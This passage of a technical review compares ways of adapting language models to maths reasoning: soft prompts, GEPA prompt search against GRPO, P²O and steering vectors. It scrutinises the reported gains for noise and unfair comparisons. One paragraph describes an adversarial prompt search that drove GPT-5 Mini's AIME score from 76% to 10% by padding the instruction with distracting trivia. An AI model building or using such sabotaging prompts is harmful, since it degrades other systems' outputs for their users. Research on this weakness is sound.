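*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) drew 256 answers per question and grouped them by final result. After reinforcement learning, the answers varied less at every level of difficulty, even on questions the base model almost never got right. On hard questions the trained model often settled on a wrong answer and lost the occasional lucky success. In *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization* (2026), Rocha Filho, Zhao and colleagues link this narrowing to the choice of strategy, which the first few tokens largely decide. For example, an answer that opens with "def solve():" becomes a program. Because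 earlier work had found that reinforcement learning concentrates on whichever style was already the most accurate, they tried training only the first tokens of each answer, such as the first 32, and left the rest to the unchanged model.

Other researchers dispute that diversity collapses. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared several trained models with their starting models at 1, 5 and 10 attempts and found that Pass@k generally rose with average accuracy. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that the lead from reinforcement learning stayed wide up to 16 attempts for models with 7 to 9 billion weights and narrowed only for one with 1.5 billion. Neither result rules out a collapse with more attempts. At 16 attempts, Zhang, Lu and colleagues' trained 4-billion-weight model was also still 8.4 points ahead.

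It's less clear how to prevent the loss. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that GRPO loses diversity unless a penalty holds the model near its starting point, and that even with the penalty the trained model can't become more diverse than it was at the start. The proof covers a simple choice between fixed options, not text generation. When Yue and colleagues tried the penalty on a language model, accuracy stayed about the same and Pass@128 was much lower. Xu and colleagues leave the penalty out to give the soft prompts room to explore.

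Xu and colleagues' soft prompts do seem to lose less diversity than full fine-tuning. With Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, IMAX overtook full GRPO beyond four attempts per problem and stayed ahead of the frozen model. Answers written with the symbolic soft prompt also contained more equations and arithmetic, and answers written with the case-splitting one contained more subgoals and checks, as the original instructions intended. Xu and colleagues also point out that the two soft prompts together solved more problems than the better one alone. This is weak evidence of diversity, because the combined figure counts twice as many attempts and would be higher even for two identical soft prompts.

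Greater accuracy doesn't have to reduce diversity, though. Zhang, Lu and colleagues' hybrid takes about 4% of its tokens from the trained model. It nearly matched that model on single attempts, and with 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, six percentage points more than the trained model.

### Why the larger model recovered less

IMAX added 20 points of Avg@4 to Qwen3-4B and only 7 to Qwen3-8B, while full GRPO added about 30 to each. On SuperGLUE, by contrast, soft prompts caught up with fine-tuning as models grew. One reason could be that soft prompts train too few numbers. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods that train few numbers by reinforcement learning, though not soft prompts, on a 1.5-billion-weight model that already reasoned at length. Averaged over six maths tests, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 40.5%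 to 44.9%, and LoRA at rank 32 reached 42.5%. VeRA, which trains only scaling vectors around fixed random matrices, reached 40.7%, or 5% of full fine-tuning's gain. They conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum number of trainable values. But one variant of LoRA beat full fine-tuning with 46.6%, and full fine-tuning gained only 4.4 points, so a few lucky answers could change each method's share of that gain a lot.

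*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives much stronger evidence that neither the size of the model nor the number of vectors is the obstacle. Zhang, Yang and colleagues took pairs of public models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it, and collected correct answers from the later model. They then trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors to make the earlier model, still frozen, write those answers. The soft prompts themselves were not trained by reinforcement learning. In 22 of 23 tests on maths, code and multi-step computer tasks, with models of 7 to 35 billion weights, they recovered at least 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The table shows three of the maths results.

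| Model before reinforcement learning | Score alone | With the soft prompt | Trained model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 43.0 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 97% |
| Qwen3-Swallow-8B | 63.7 | 82.3 | 83.0 | 96% |
| Qwen3-Swallow-30B | 72.9 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 99.8% |

On another model, with 20 billion weights, a soft prompt of two vectors recovered 51% of the gain, eight vectors recovered 74% and 32 recovered 90%. Xu and colleagues' choice of 32 vectors was therefore probably not what held Qwen3-8B back. On the 20-billion-weight model, a LoRA with slightly more trained numbers than the 256-vector soft prompt did about equally well, at 95.7% against the soft prompt's 96.1%.

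These shares are somewhat too high, because Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested each soft prompt at several points in training and reported its best test score. In one run the share peaked at 92.6% and ended at 85.7%. A separate experiment was fairer because it used only the final version of each soft prompt. These recovered 97% of the gain in maths and in following instructions, 80% in science and 73% in code.

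The model in that experiment began as Qwen3-4B-Base, the same base model that Xu and colleagues used, but other researchers had fine-tuned it on worked solutions before the reinforcement learning. It scored 55.9% on the 2024 AIME with no soft prompt, 80.9% with one and 81.8% after reinforcement learning. All the frozen models in this study had already learned to write long solutions in the right format, so the soft prompts only had to recover what reinforcement learning added, whereas Xu and colleagues' Qwen3 soft prompts also had to get a raw base model to write such solutions.

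The training signal also differed. GRPO can learn only from the model's own attempts, whereas Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained their soft prompts directly on thousands of finished answers. These answers came from a model closely related to the frozen one, which may explain why supervised training worked so well for them and so badly for Xu and colleagues. Filtering out wrong answers made only a modest difference. On the 20-billion-weight model, the soft prompt recovered 96.1% of the gain when all the training answers were right and 90.5% when 31% of them were wrong.

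They compared next-token probabilities on 100 maths problems to see what a soft prompt had learned. The soft prompt closed 87% of the distance between the frozen model and the trained one, mostly by making the model question its intermediate results. It raised the probability of "But" and "Check" and lowered that of "So" and "Thus". Written instructions to check the work closed at most 2% of the distance, which is consistent with the failure of Xu and colleagues' text strategies.

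When only the answer tokens could attend to the soft prompt, 80% of the improvement remained. When only the tokens before the answer could, 33% remained. Most of the benefit therefore came while the model was writing, whereas Fan and colleagues had concluded that soft prompts help a model understand the question and then distract it as it writes.

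## Text prompts rewritten by a language model against reinforcement learning: GEPA

Xu and colleagues tested written strategies without searching for better wording. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) searched by having a language model rewrite the prompts. They reported that the rewritten prompts beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by about six points on average over six tasks. On the two maths tasks, however, GRPO scored six points higher on one and nearly the same on the other.

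### Ways to search for words

Finding the best prompt can be intractable, so practical methods look for a better one. The older methods use the model's gradients. AutoPrompt, from 2020, works on one position of the prompt at a time. It computes how the loss would change if the embedding at that position moved slightly in any direction, and uses this to rank every word in the vocabulary by predicted improvement. It then tries the top few words and keeps the best. It has to test them because the prediction is reliable only for small changes to the embedding, and swapping one word for another usually makes a large change.

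Hard Prompts Made Easy, from 2023, learns vectors, as soft-prompt training does, and snaps each one to the nearest word in the embedding table. Snapping can lose most of what training found. In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, "check" is at (1, 0), "list" at (0, 1) and "of" at (0.1, 0.1). Training settles on (0.5, 0.4), which pushes the model towards both checking and listing. The nearest word is "of", at a distance of 0.50, against 0.64 for "check" and 0.78 for "list", so snapping loses both effects. To reduce this loss, the method snaps at every training step, computes the gradient at the snapped words and applies it to the unsnapped vectors. This steers training towards vectors that still work after snapping.

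Both methods need access to the model's internals, and their prompts often read as gibberish. A language model that rewrites the prompt needs only text and scores, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. *No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of rewriting on five hard reasoning tasks, none of them competition maths. One kind paraphrases and recombines prompts at random, and the other shows the rewriting model what went wrong. The starting instruction scored 77.5%, the random method EvoPrompt scored 81.2%, and two methods that learn from errors scored 88.1% and 89.4%. Prompts rewritten from errors alone tend to fill up with details of particular examples, so Shi and colleagues also showed the rewriting model some successes and had it shorten the prompt whenever progress stalled, which raised the score to 94.1%.

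Some researchers call written feedback a "textual gradient". *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) disputes the comparison but finds that feedback often helps. Asking a model to rewrite a prompt without feedback brought no significant improvement.

### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, can improve a single prompt or the prompts of a pipeline that calls the model several times, for example once to search for documents and once to answer. It splits the training problems into a feedback set and a selection set, starts from a short instruction, and repeats these steps:

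1. It picks a prompt from the pool of prompts it has kept so far.
2. It runs that prompt on three problems from the feedback set and records what the model wrote, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
3. It gives these records and the current prompt to a language model and asks for a better prompt. In a pipeline it changes one prompt at a time, in rotation. The request tells the model to include niche facts about the task and any strategy that seems to work generally.
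4. It runs the new prompt on the same three problems and discards it if the score hasn't improved.
5. Otherwise it scores the new prompt on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to step 1. For each selection problem, GEPA finds the prompts with the best score on that problem. It then drops any prompt that another prompt matches on every problem and beats on at least one. Suppose prompt A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 3 and 4, and prompt C solves 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A solves both of those problems and also problem 3. A is among the best on three problems and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. A search that always rewrote the highest-scoring prompt would never rewrite B, although only B solves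 problem 4.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this choice on four tasks, none of them maths. GEPA gained 12.4 points on average over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 when always rewriting the top-scoring candidate and 5.1 when keeping the best four.

### The Qwen3-8B results

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, using several benchmarks. HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and in HoVer the model must find the articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as using a word at least three times. In PUPA, the model rewrites a user's request to hide private details before an outside model sees it. LiveBench-Math is the maths part of a regularly updated benchmark.

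The table also includes the earlier prompt optimiser MIPROv2 and a variant of GEPA that merges prompts from separate branches of the search. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task.

| Task | Base | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA with merging | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 64.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 28.23 | 3,593 |
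| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 51.67 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 86.26 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 | 52.40 | 3,936 |

HotpotQA and HoVer account for 93% of GEPA's lead over GRPO. Across the other four tasks, GEPA averages 53.6 and GRPO 53.0. On AIME-2025, GEPA's gain was 44% of GRPO's. On LiveBench-Math it was 127%, but GRPO gained only 2.6 points there, so that percentage means little.

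The claim in GEPA's abstract that it needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The full search on that task used 3,593 rollouts, and over the six tasks GEPA used about a sixth of GRPO's rollout budget.

### Why search pipelines gained more than maths

An example prompt from HotpotQA shows that GEPA's large gains come from a few sentences of task information that a model could not get from the starting instruction. The pipeline searches once, summarises the result and then has the model write a second search query. The starting instruction for that query listed only the fields to read and the fields to produce. GEPA's version explains that the first search usually covers one of the things in the question, and that the second should look for the missing document rather than rephrase the question. For example, it explains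 that if the first search finds the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

An AIME problem already states the task in full. A prompt can advise the model to check its work or try small cases, but the model still has to find the idea that fits the problem and carry it out. Hints written for a particular problem can help a great deal, as they did in Yu and colleagues' AIME test, but a single prompt for the whole exam can't include a hint for every question.

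Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on the 2024 AIME in *p1*, and the resulting prompt included facts about unit-length segments joining the two axes. It scored 46.9% on the 2025 exam, against 47.0% with no search. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found similarly specific content in GEPA prompts for algebra proofs and graduate-level science questions. The prompts roughly doubled in length and gained named techniques, such as Eisenstein's criterion, and warnings about the format of the proof language. Such knowledge helps if the same situation comes up again, which happens more often in a fixed pipeline than in competition maths.

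A test on HotpotQA without the search step helps check this explanation. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) gave two newer models each question together with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. GEPA's prompt lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 0.6 points, which is within the noise, and for Qwen3.8-27B GEPA returned the starting instruction. Without the search step, the extra rules had little to fix, though the newer models may also have needed less instruction.

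### How fair the comparison is

GEPA received more information than GRPO, which got only one number per rollout. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's feedback listed the relevant documents that the pipeline had failed to find, and on IFBench it listed the constraints that the answer broke. Part of GEPA's purpose is to use written feedback, which GRPO cannot do, so the result compares two sources of information as well as two ways of adapting a model.

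GRPO's training setup was also modest. Agrawal and colleagues trained the pipelines using LoRA at rank 16, with code from *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025). Each of the 500 training steps produced 48 rollouts, but the weights changed only once every 20 steps. Taken literally, that means 25 updates in the whole run, which could explain why GRPO gained just one point on HotpotQA.

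Agrawal and colleagues answer part of this objection by also testing full fine-tuning. On a version of HoVer with two searches instead of three, GEPA beat GRPO with full fine-tuning by about as much as it had beaten GRPO with LoRA. They report no such test for maths, and it isn't clear which kind of training the maths runs used. They write in the main text that GRPO used LoRA, but in the appendix that it trained all the weights for systems with a single prompt, which include the systems for both maths tasks.

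The maths runs also had little data. GRPO and GEPA shared 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, half for learning and half for selection. In *P^2O*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by GRPO on 5,000 problems, with six rollouts per problem in each of ten passes, or 300,000 rollouts in all. Its AIME-2025 score rose from 22.1% to 37.1% with one training set and to 42.9% with another. GEPA's gain of 4.7 points would be 31% or 22% of those gains of 15 and 21 points. The comparison is rough because the two papers start from different base scores, but it suggests that the 44% share overstates how close the text prompt comes to reinforcement learning.

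Each method had five attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems. GRPO got 57 of the 150 answers right, GEPA 48 and the base model 41. If the answers were independent, the standard error on the difference between GRPO and GEPA would be about 5.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the six-point gap. GRPO's lead over the base model would be about two standard errors, and GEPA's would be less than one.

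### MIPROv2 and lucky prompts

MIPROv2 scored 30 out of 150 on AIME-2025, eleven fewer than the base model with no optimisation. It searches jointly over the instruction and a set of solved examples to show alongside it. In these experiments it collected 18 candidates for each, then used Bayesian optimisation to choose combinations. It kept an estimate of which candidates do well, tried promising combinations, updated the estimate with the scores and finally validated the best.

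Solved examples may distract the model if the new problem needs another approach, as happened with some of Yu and colleagues' long prompts. But examples don't always hurt, since MIPROv2 raised the AIME score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial OpenAI model, from 49.3% to 51.3%. The drop could also come from an unlucky choice of prompt, because MIPROv2 had only 45 problems for comparing candidates.

The best of many candidates looks good partly because it was lucky. Giummarra and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how large this effect is when no candidate is really better than the starting prompt:

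apparent gain ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here n is the number of selection problems, k the number of candidates and σ the standard deviation, across problems, of the difference between the candidate's score and the starting prompt's. For their GEPA run on HotpotQA with DeepSeek, n was 100, k was 9 and σ was 0.181, so the rule gives 3.8 points. The run gained 1.3 points on the selection set, and that gain disappeared on the test set. On MATH-500, with three candidates and a σ of 0.231, the rule gives 3.4 points. The run gained 6.0 points, and the gain held up on the test set. With the same σ, ten candidates and 45 selection problems, as in Agrawal and colleagues' AIME split, a selected prompt that was really no better than the starting prompt would look about seven points better.

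The same problem occurs outside maths. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tested 36 prompts on a set of online comments. The best prompt gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points expected from chance alone when picking the best of 36. On a second dataset, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the best gain was 2.7 times what chance would give.

A small net gain in score can result from many answers changing in both directions. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tracked which answers changed as their search revised the prompt. In five of nine settings, the number of changed answers was at least five times the net change, and in one case 17 outcomes changed for a net change of one question. A prompt that helps on some problems and hurts on others is weak evidence that the model has improved at the task.

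### Moving a prompt to another model

A text prompt can be given to any language model, whereas a soft prompt is tied to one model's embeddings and usually doesn't fit another model, which may have vectors of a different length. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had found with Qwen3-8B, without changing them.

| Task | GPT-4.1 Mini, starting prompt | Prompt found with Qwen3-8B | Prompt found with GPT-4.1 Mini |
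|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.00 | 65.67 | 69.00 |
| IFBench | 47.79 | 49.83 | 52.72 |
| HoVer | 46.33 | 54.67 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 78.57 | 90.05 | 94.47 |
| AIME-2025 | 49.33 | 52.67 | 59.33 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 59.31 | 64.13 |
| Average | 53.03 | 62.03 | 65.22 |

The transferred prompts kept 74% of the average gain. They also beat MIPROv2 and two other optimisers, which searched directly on GPT-4.1 Mini and achieved average gains of 3.3 to 6.1 points.

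Most of what transferred was knowledge about the pipelines. The borrowed prompt kept 89% of the gain on HotpotQA and did better than the model's own prompt on HoVer, but it kept only a third of the gain on AIME and a fifth on LiveBench-Math. The maths gains are small, so noise could change these two shares a lot, but the pattern fits the idea that rules about a task transfer between models better than advice on solving problems.

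The prompt GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini raised the model's AIME score by ten percentage points, from 74 correct answers out of 150 to 89. That is more than twice the gain GEPA produced for Qwen3-8B, so the exam alone doesn't explain Qwen3-8B's small gain. Agrawal and colleagues had no GRPO run on GPT-4.1 Mini for comparison because OpenAI keeps the model's weights secret.

### When prompt search helps on maths

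Gao and colleagues studied why the same prompt search works on one task and fails on another. They used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write prompts, with the frozen original's accuracy under each prompt as the reward. This raised the IFBench score from 35.0% to 39.5%, while GEPA reached 39.1%. Neither method improved the score on AIME.

Their explanation is that a prompt's measured score varies for two reasons, luck in the answers and real differences between prompts. For N prompts on one problem, with M answers per prompt, the expected variance of the measured scores is

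((N − 1) / N²) × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ) / M + (1 / N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

where pₙ is the chance that the model solves the problem with prompt n and p̄ is the average of these chances. The first term is luck, and it shrinks with more answers. The second is the difference that a search needs to detect. With two prompts that succeed 40% and 60% of the time, and four answers each, the luck term is 0.03 and the real difference 0.01. With 128 answers each, the luck term falls to 0.0009.

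Testing prompts on more problems also reduces the effect of luck, but it can hide a real difference between prompts. If prompt A solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10%, and prompt B does the reverse, either problem alone shows a clear difference. Averaged over both problems, each prompt scores 50%, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. Gao and colleagues found this pattern on AIME, whereas on IFBench a prompt that helps with one request tends to help with the others.

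They therefore trained on fewer problems. They tried 16 prompts on every problem from the 2024 AIME, with 128 answers for each, and looked for the pair of problems on which the prompts' true success rates differed most. Training the prompt writer on one such pair produced a prompt that also worked on later exams and on HMMT, a student competition run by Harvard and MIT.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT, Nov 2025 | HMMT, Feb 2026 |
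|---|---|---|---|---|
| no search | 47.0 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 27.9 |
| GEPA | 46.9 | 54.2 | 40.6 | 27.1 |
| reinforcement learning on all 30 problems | 47.2 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 27.0 |
| reinforcement learning on two problems | 54.0 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 29.4 |

Each score averages 64 answers per problem, so luck in the answers can't explain a seven-point gain. But the choice of problems mattered a lot. Another high-ranking pair gave 50.1% on the 2025 AIME, a group of four gave 48.2%, and two single problems gave 47.8% and 45.0%. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair added only 1.3 points. The prompt was not compared with training the weights, so we don't know how much of the gain from weight training it recovered.

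The winning prompt contains no mathematics. It tells the model to write out its raw thoughts, including dead ends, doubts and backtracking. The soft prompts of Zhang, Yang and colleagues had led the model to question itself in a similar way, while written instructions to check its work had not, so a prompt's wording seems to matter more than the advice it gives.

#### Two results that look better for text prompts

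Giummarra and colleagues' results on maths are more favourable to GEPA. On 250 problems from MATH-500, GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 82.8% to 90.4%. A hand-written prompt reached 87.2% and 86.8% respectively.

Much of DeepSeek's gain seems to come from how the answers are presented. GEPA's prompt tells the model to give only the boxed answer, to prefer exact values to decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a set form. The share of answers with a readable box rose from 90.4% to 94.0%, which could account for up to 3.6 of the 5.6 points gained.

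Qwen's gain is harder to dismiss. With GEPA's prompt, the model solved 22 problems it had missed before and missed three it had solved. Fifteen of the net 19 came from intermediate algebra, where the score rose from 33 to 48 out of 52, so something specific to that topic had probably been going wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, rewrote the prompt and may have supplied knowledge that Qwen lacked. The new prompt made the average input about nine times longer and raised total token use by 63%, even though the answers were shorter.

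*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) reports an even larger gain. The paper varies what the rewriting model sees in a search similar to GEPA's, with Qwen3.5-9B both answering the questions and rewriting the prompts. Showing it only failures raised the LiveBench-Math score from 34.0% to 67.7%, while the other eight strategies reached between 40.8% and 62.2%. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, the best strategy raised the score from 62.7% to 70.2%. On GPQA, the graduate science questions, every rewritten prompt scored below the starting one.

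Zhou and Cheng's gain of 34 points on LiveBench-Math is ten times that of Agrawal and colleagues' GEPA run with Qwen3-8B, which started at 48.7%. Zhou and Cheng started from a one-line prompt asking the model to answer the question, turned off its extended reasoning and marked any answer longer than 4,096 tokens as wrong. Part of their gain could therefore come from answers that now finish within the limit. They don't claim that the model reasons better.

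A prompt can also change a model's maths score without changing how well it does the maths. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction about answer format. The AIME-2025 score dropped from 76% to 10% because most responses ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer.

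### Prompt search and weight training together

Lu and colleagues use prompt search to give GRPO something to learn from on problems where every rollout fails, since generating more rollouts often doesn't help. Their method, P²O, trains Qwen3 models in rounds:

1. It marks as hard any problem that the model solves at most once in six rollouts.
2. It runs GEPA to find prompts that help with those problems.
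3. In the next round, the model answers the hard problems with these prompts in place.
4. The GRPO update then treats the answers as if the model had written them without the prompt, so the finished model doesn't need one.
5. The update ignores tokens whose probability differs too much with and without the prompt, because these could destabilise training.

The scores below are for Qwen3-8B after training on 5,000 problems from the DeepScaler collection. In the version of GEPA shown, the starting copy of Qwen3-8B rewrote the prompts.

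| Test | Base | GRPO | P²O |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.1 | 42.9 | 45.4 |
| MATH-500 | 81.6 | 90.8 | 91.6 |
| Average of six maths tests | 47.0 | 61.7 | 65.6 |

The fourth step is essential. In an ablation on Qwen3-4B, P²O averaged 65.2%, but only 55.6% when the update left the prompt in place, because the model came to rely on instructions that were absent at test time. GRPO alone averaged 60.5%.

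Some of P²O's advantage may come from variation between training runs. With Qwen3-4B on the same problems, GRPO averaged 60.5% with six rollouts per problem, but only 56.4% with eight and 57.0% with twelve, despite the extra computation. P²O beat the best of these averages by 4.2 points, about the same as the spread among them. But it beat six-rollout GRPO on average with every model and training set that Lu and colleagues tried, by up to 8.2 points.

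Qwen3-4B did better in all four settings when trained with prompts written by its own starting copy than with prompts written by Kimi-K2, a much larger model, even though Kimi-K2's prompts scored higher during the search. On one training set, the averages were 63.0% and 58.5%. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from reasoning close to its own.

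## Steering vectors: one learned vector per layer against full fine-tuning

Sinii and colleagues trained one steering vector per layer by reinforcement learning and compared the result with full fine-tuning in 16 settings. The vectors recovered at least about 80% of full fine-tuning's gain in every setting and exceeded it in five. Xu and colleagues' soft prompts, trained with GRPO, recovered between 23% and 69% of the gain in average accuracy on MATH-500. But some of Sinii and colleagues' models start from such low scores that the high shares are hard to interpret.

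### Sixteen comparisons on GSM8K and MATH

The vectors start at zero, so the model behaves normally until training changes them. In Llama-3.1-8B, they contain 131,072 trained numbers, while the model's 8 billion weights stay frozen.

Sinii and colleagues used two base models (Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B), a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. They trained each on either GSM8K or MATH and tested it on 500 problems from each set, with eight answers per problem. An answer earned a reward only if the correct result was in a LaTeX box. They also trained rank-4 LoRA adapters.

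| Model | Trained on → tested on | Alone | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share, vectors | Share, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K → GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 | 94% | 97% |
| | GSM8K → MATH | 1.5 | 48.7 | 49.3 | 40.8 | 120% | 122% |
| | MATH → MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 | 116% | 121% |
| | MATH → GSM8K | 0.6 | 69.6 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 101% | 106% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K → GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 | 88% | 98% |
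| | GSM8K → MATH | 28.7 | 61.8 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 89% | 96% |
| | MATH → MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 | 88% | 97% |
| | MATH → GSM8K | 29.3 | 76.4 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 88% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K → GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 92% | 97% |
| | GSM8K → MATH | 0.8 | 22.8 | 19.3 | 16.9 | 137% | 115% |
| | MATH → MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 | 80% | 88% |
| | MATH → GSM8K | 1.1 | 45.2 | 52.5 | 52.1 | 87% | 101% |
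| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K → GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 100% | 91% |
| | GSM8K → MATH | 32.5 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 46.7 | 113% | 117% |
| | MATH → MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 | 92% | 90% |
| | MATH → GSM8K | 66.0 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 85.0 | 95% | 100% |

The vectors match full fine-tuning in one setting and trail it in ten, by 4.8 points on average. With 500 test problems, a single gap of five points could be partly luck. But on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the vectors trail by four to seven points in all four settings, so the shortfall there is probably real.

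In the ten settings where steering vectors trail full fine-tuning, LoRA cuts the average shortfall from 4.8 points to 1.4. It closes the gap completely in only two, both with Llama models trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K. Sinii and colleagues' table therefore doesn't support their claim that LoRA "always bridges the remaining gap".

Three of the five wins for vectors come from training on GSM8K and testing on the harder MATH problems. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training so few numbers prevents overfitting. Weak full fine-tuning runs could also explain the wins. Full fine-tuning can make any change that LoRA can, yet LoRA scored higher in seven of the 16 settings, so full fine-tuning can't have found the best weights in those seven. Sinii and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings. A share above 100% therefore compares vectors with these particular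 full fine-tuning runs, not with the best that full fine-tuning could achieve.

For a 7-billion-weight model, training only the vectors shrinks the optimiser's records from 7.1 gigabytes to 98 kilobytes. Sinii and colleagues time a training step at 5.3 seconds for full fine-tuning and 0.06 seconds for vectors. These times seem to leave out generating the rollouts, since the steps would add up to 28 minutes per pass through the data, but the actual runs took hours on 16 GPUs.

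### What a start below 1% implies

Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 0.6% on grade-school word problems without steering vectors and 73.8% with one learned vector in each of its 28 layers. Answer format probably accounts for much of the low starting score. Alibaba's Qwen team tests its base models on both benchmarks with four worked examples in the prompt, which also show the model the expected answer format.

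Such a low starting accuracy can inflate the share of fine-tuning's gain that the vectors recover. If a few worked examples in the prompt would have raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's starting accuracy on GSM8K to 60%, the vectors would have recovered 13.8 of the 18.9 points gained by fine-tuning, or 73% instead of 94%.

It also makes training harder, because the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that are all wrong. If all problems were equally hard, a success rate of 0.63% would give at least one right answer in about 10% of groups of 16 rollouts and about 33% of groups of 64. Sinii and colleagues used 64 rollouts per problem for the two models whose success rates started near zero and 16 for the other two.

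Full fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH from 0.8% to 27.4%, still below the 32.5% that the instruction-following version scored before any of this training. Steering vectors raised it to 22.1%, achieving 80% of full fine-tuning's gain, but that gain was modest for this model.

The instruction-following Llama gives the cleanest comparison because it already tended to answer questions. Its vectors recovered between 92% and 113% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Those gains are only 14 to 21 points, so a point or two of noise shifts the share by up to 14 percentage points.

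### Why LoRA gets closer

Sinii and colleagues suspect that the vectors fall short because the same vector is added to every token's hidden state. They therefore applied LoRA to the matrix that writes each feed-forward layer's output into the hidden state, so that the change depends on the token. The LoRA did not change the attention matrices, as in Petrov and colleagues' counting task.

The effect on attention in the next layer is easy to work out if we ignore the rescaling that models apply to hidden states between layers. Let H again be the frozen query and key matrices multiplied together. Without steering, the score that position i gives to position j is hᵢ · Hhⱼ, where hᵢ and hⱼ are their hidden states. Adding the steering vector s to both gives

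(hᵢ + s) · H(hⱼ + s) = hᵢ · Hhⱼ + s · Hhⱼ + terms that don't depend on j

The last terms raise all of position i's scores equally, so they cancel when the layer turns scores into weights. This leaves a bonus for token j that is the same for every position attending to it. If tokens A and B score 2 and 1, a bonus of 3 for B alone raises its share of the attention from 27% to 88%.

A steering vector can therefore change which tokens attract attention, which a prefix can't do within its own layer. But it can't make one position attend to token A and another to token B if A's attention score was previously higher than B's by the same margin at both positions. LoRA doesn't have this limit because the change it makes differs between positions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may have needed this finer control, though the experiment doesn't test that.

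### Harder tests, and one layer at a time

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested steering vectors on harder problems and asked which layers mattered. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the DeepScaleR problems and averaged the scores on six benchmarks: two AIME exams, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. They trained vectors at all layers together and, in separate runs, a single vector at each layer.

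They scored the models both with sampling, as in training, and with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The table gives both scores, with each share calculated from the base model's score under the same decoding method.

| Model | What they trained | Sampled | Share | Greedy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | nothing | 14.3 | | 24.8 | |
| | vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 51% | 38.7 | 66% |
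| | vector at the last layer but one | 36.9 | 77% | 39.6 | 70% |
| | vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 87% | 43.9 | 90% |
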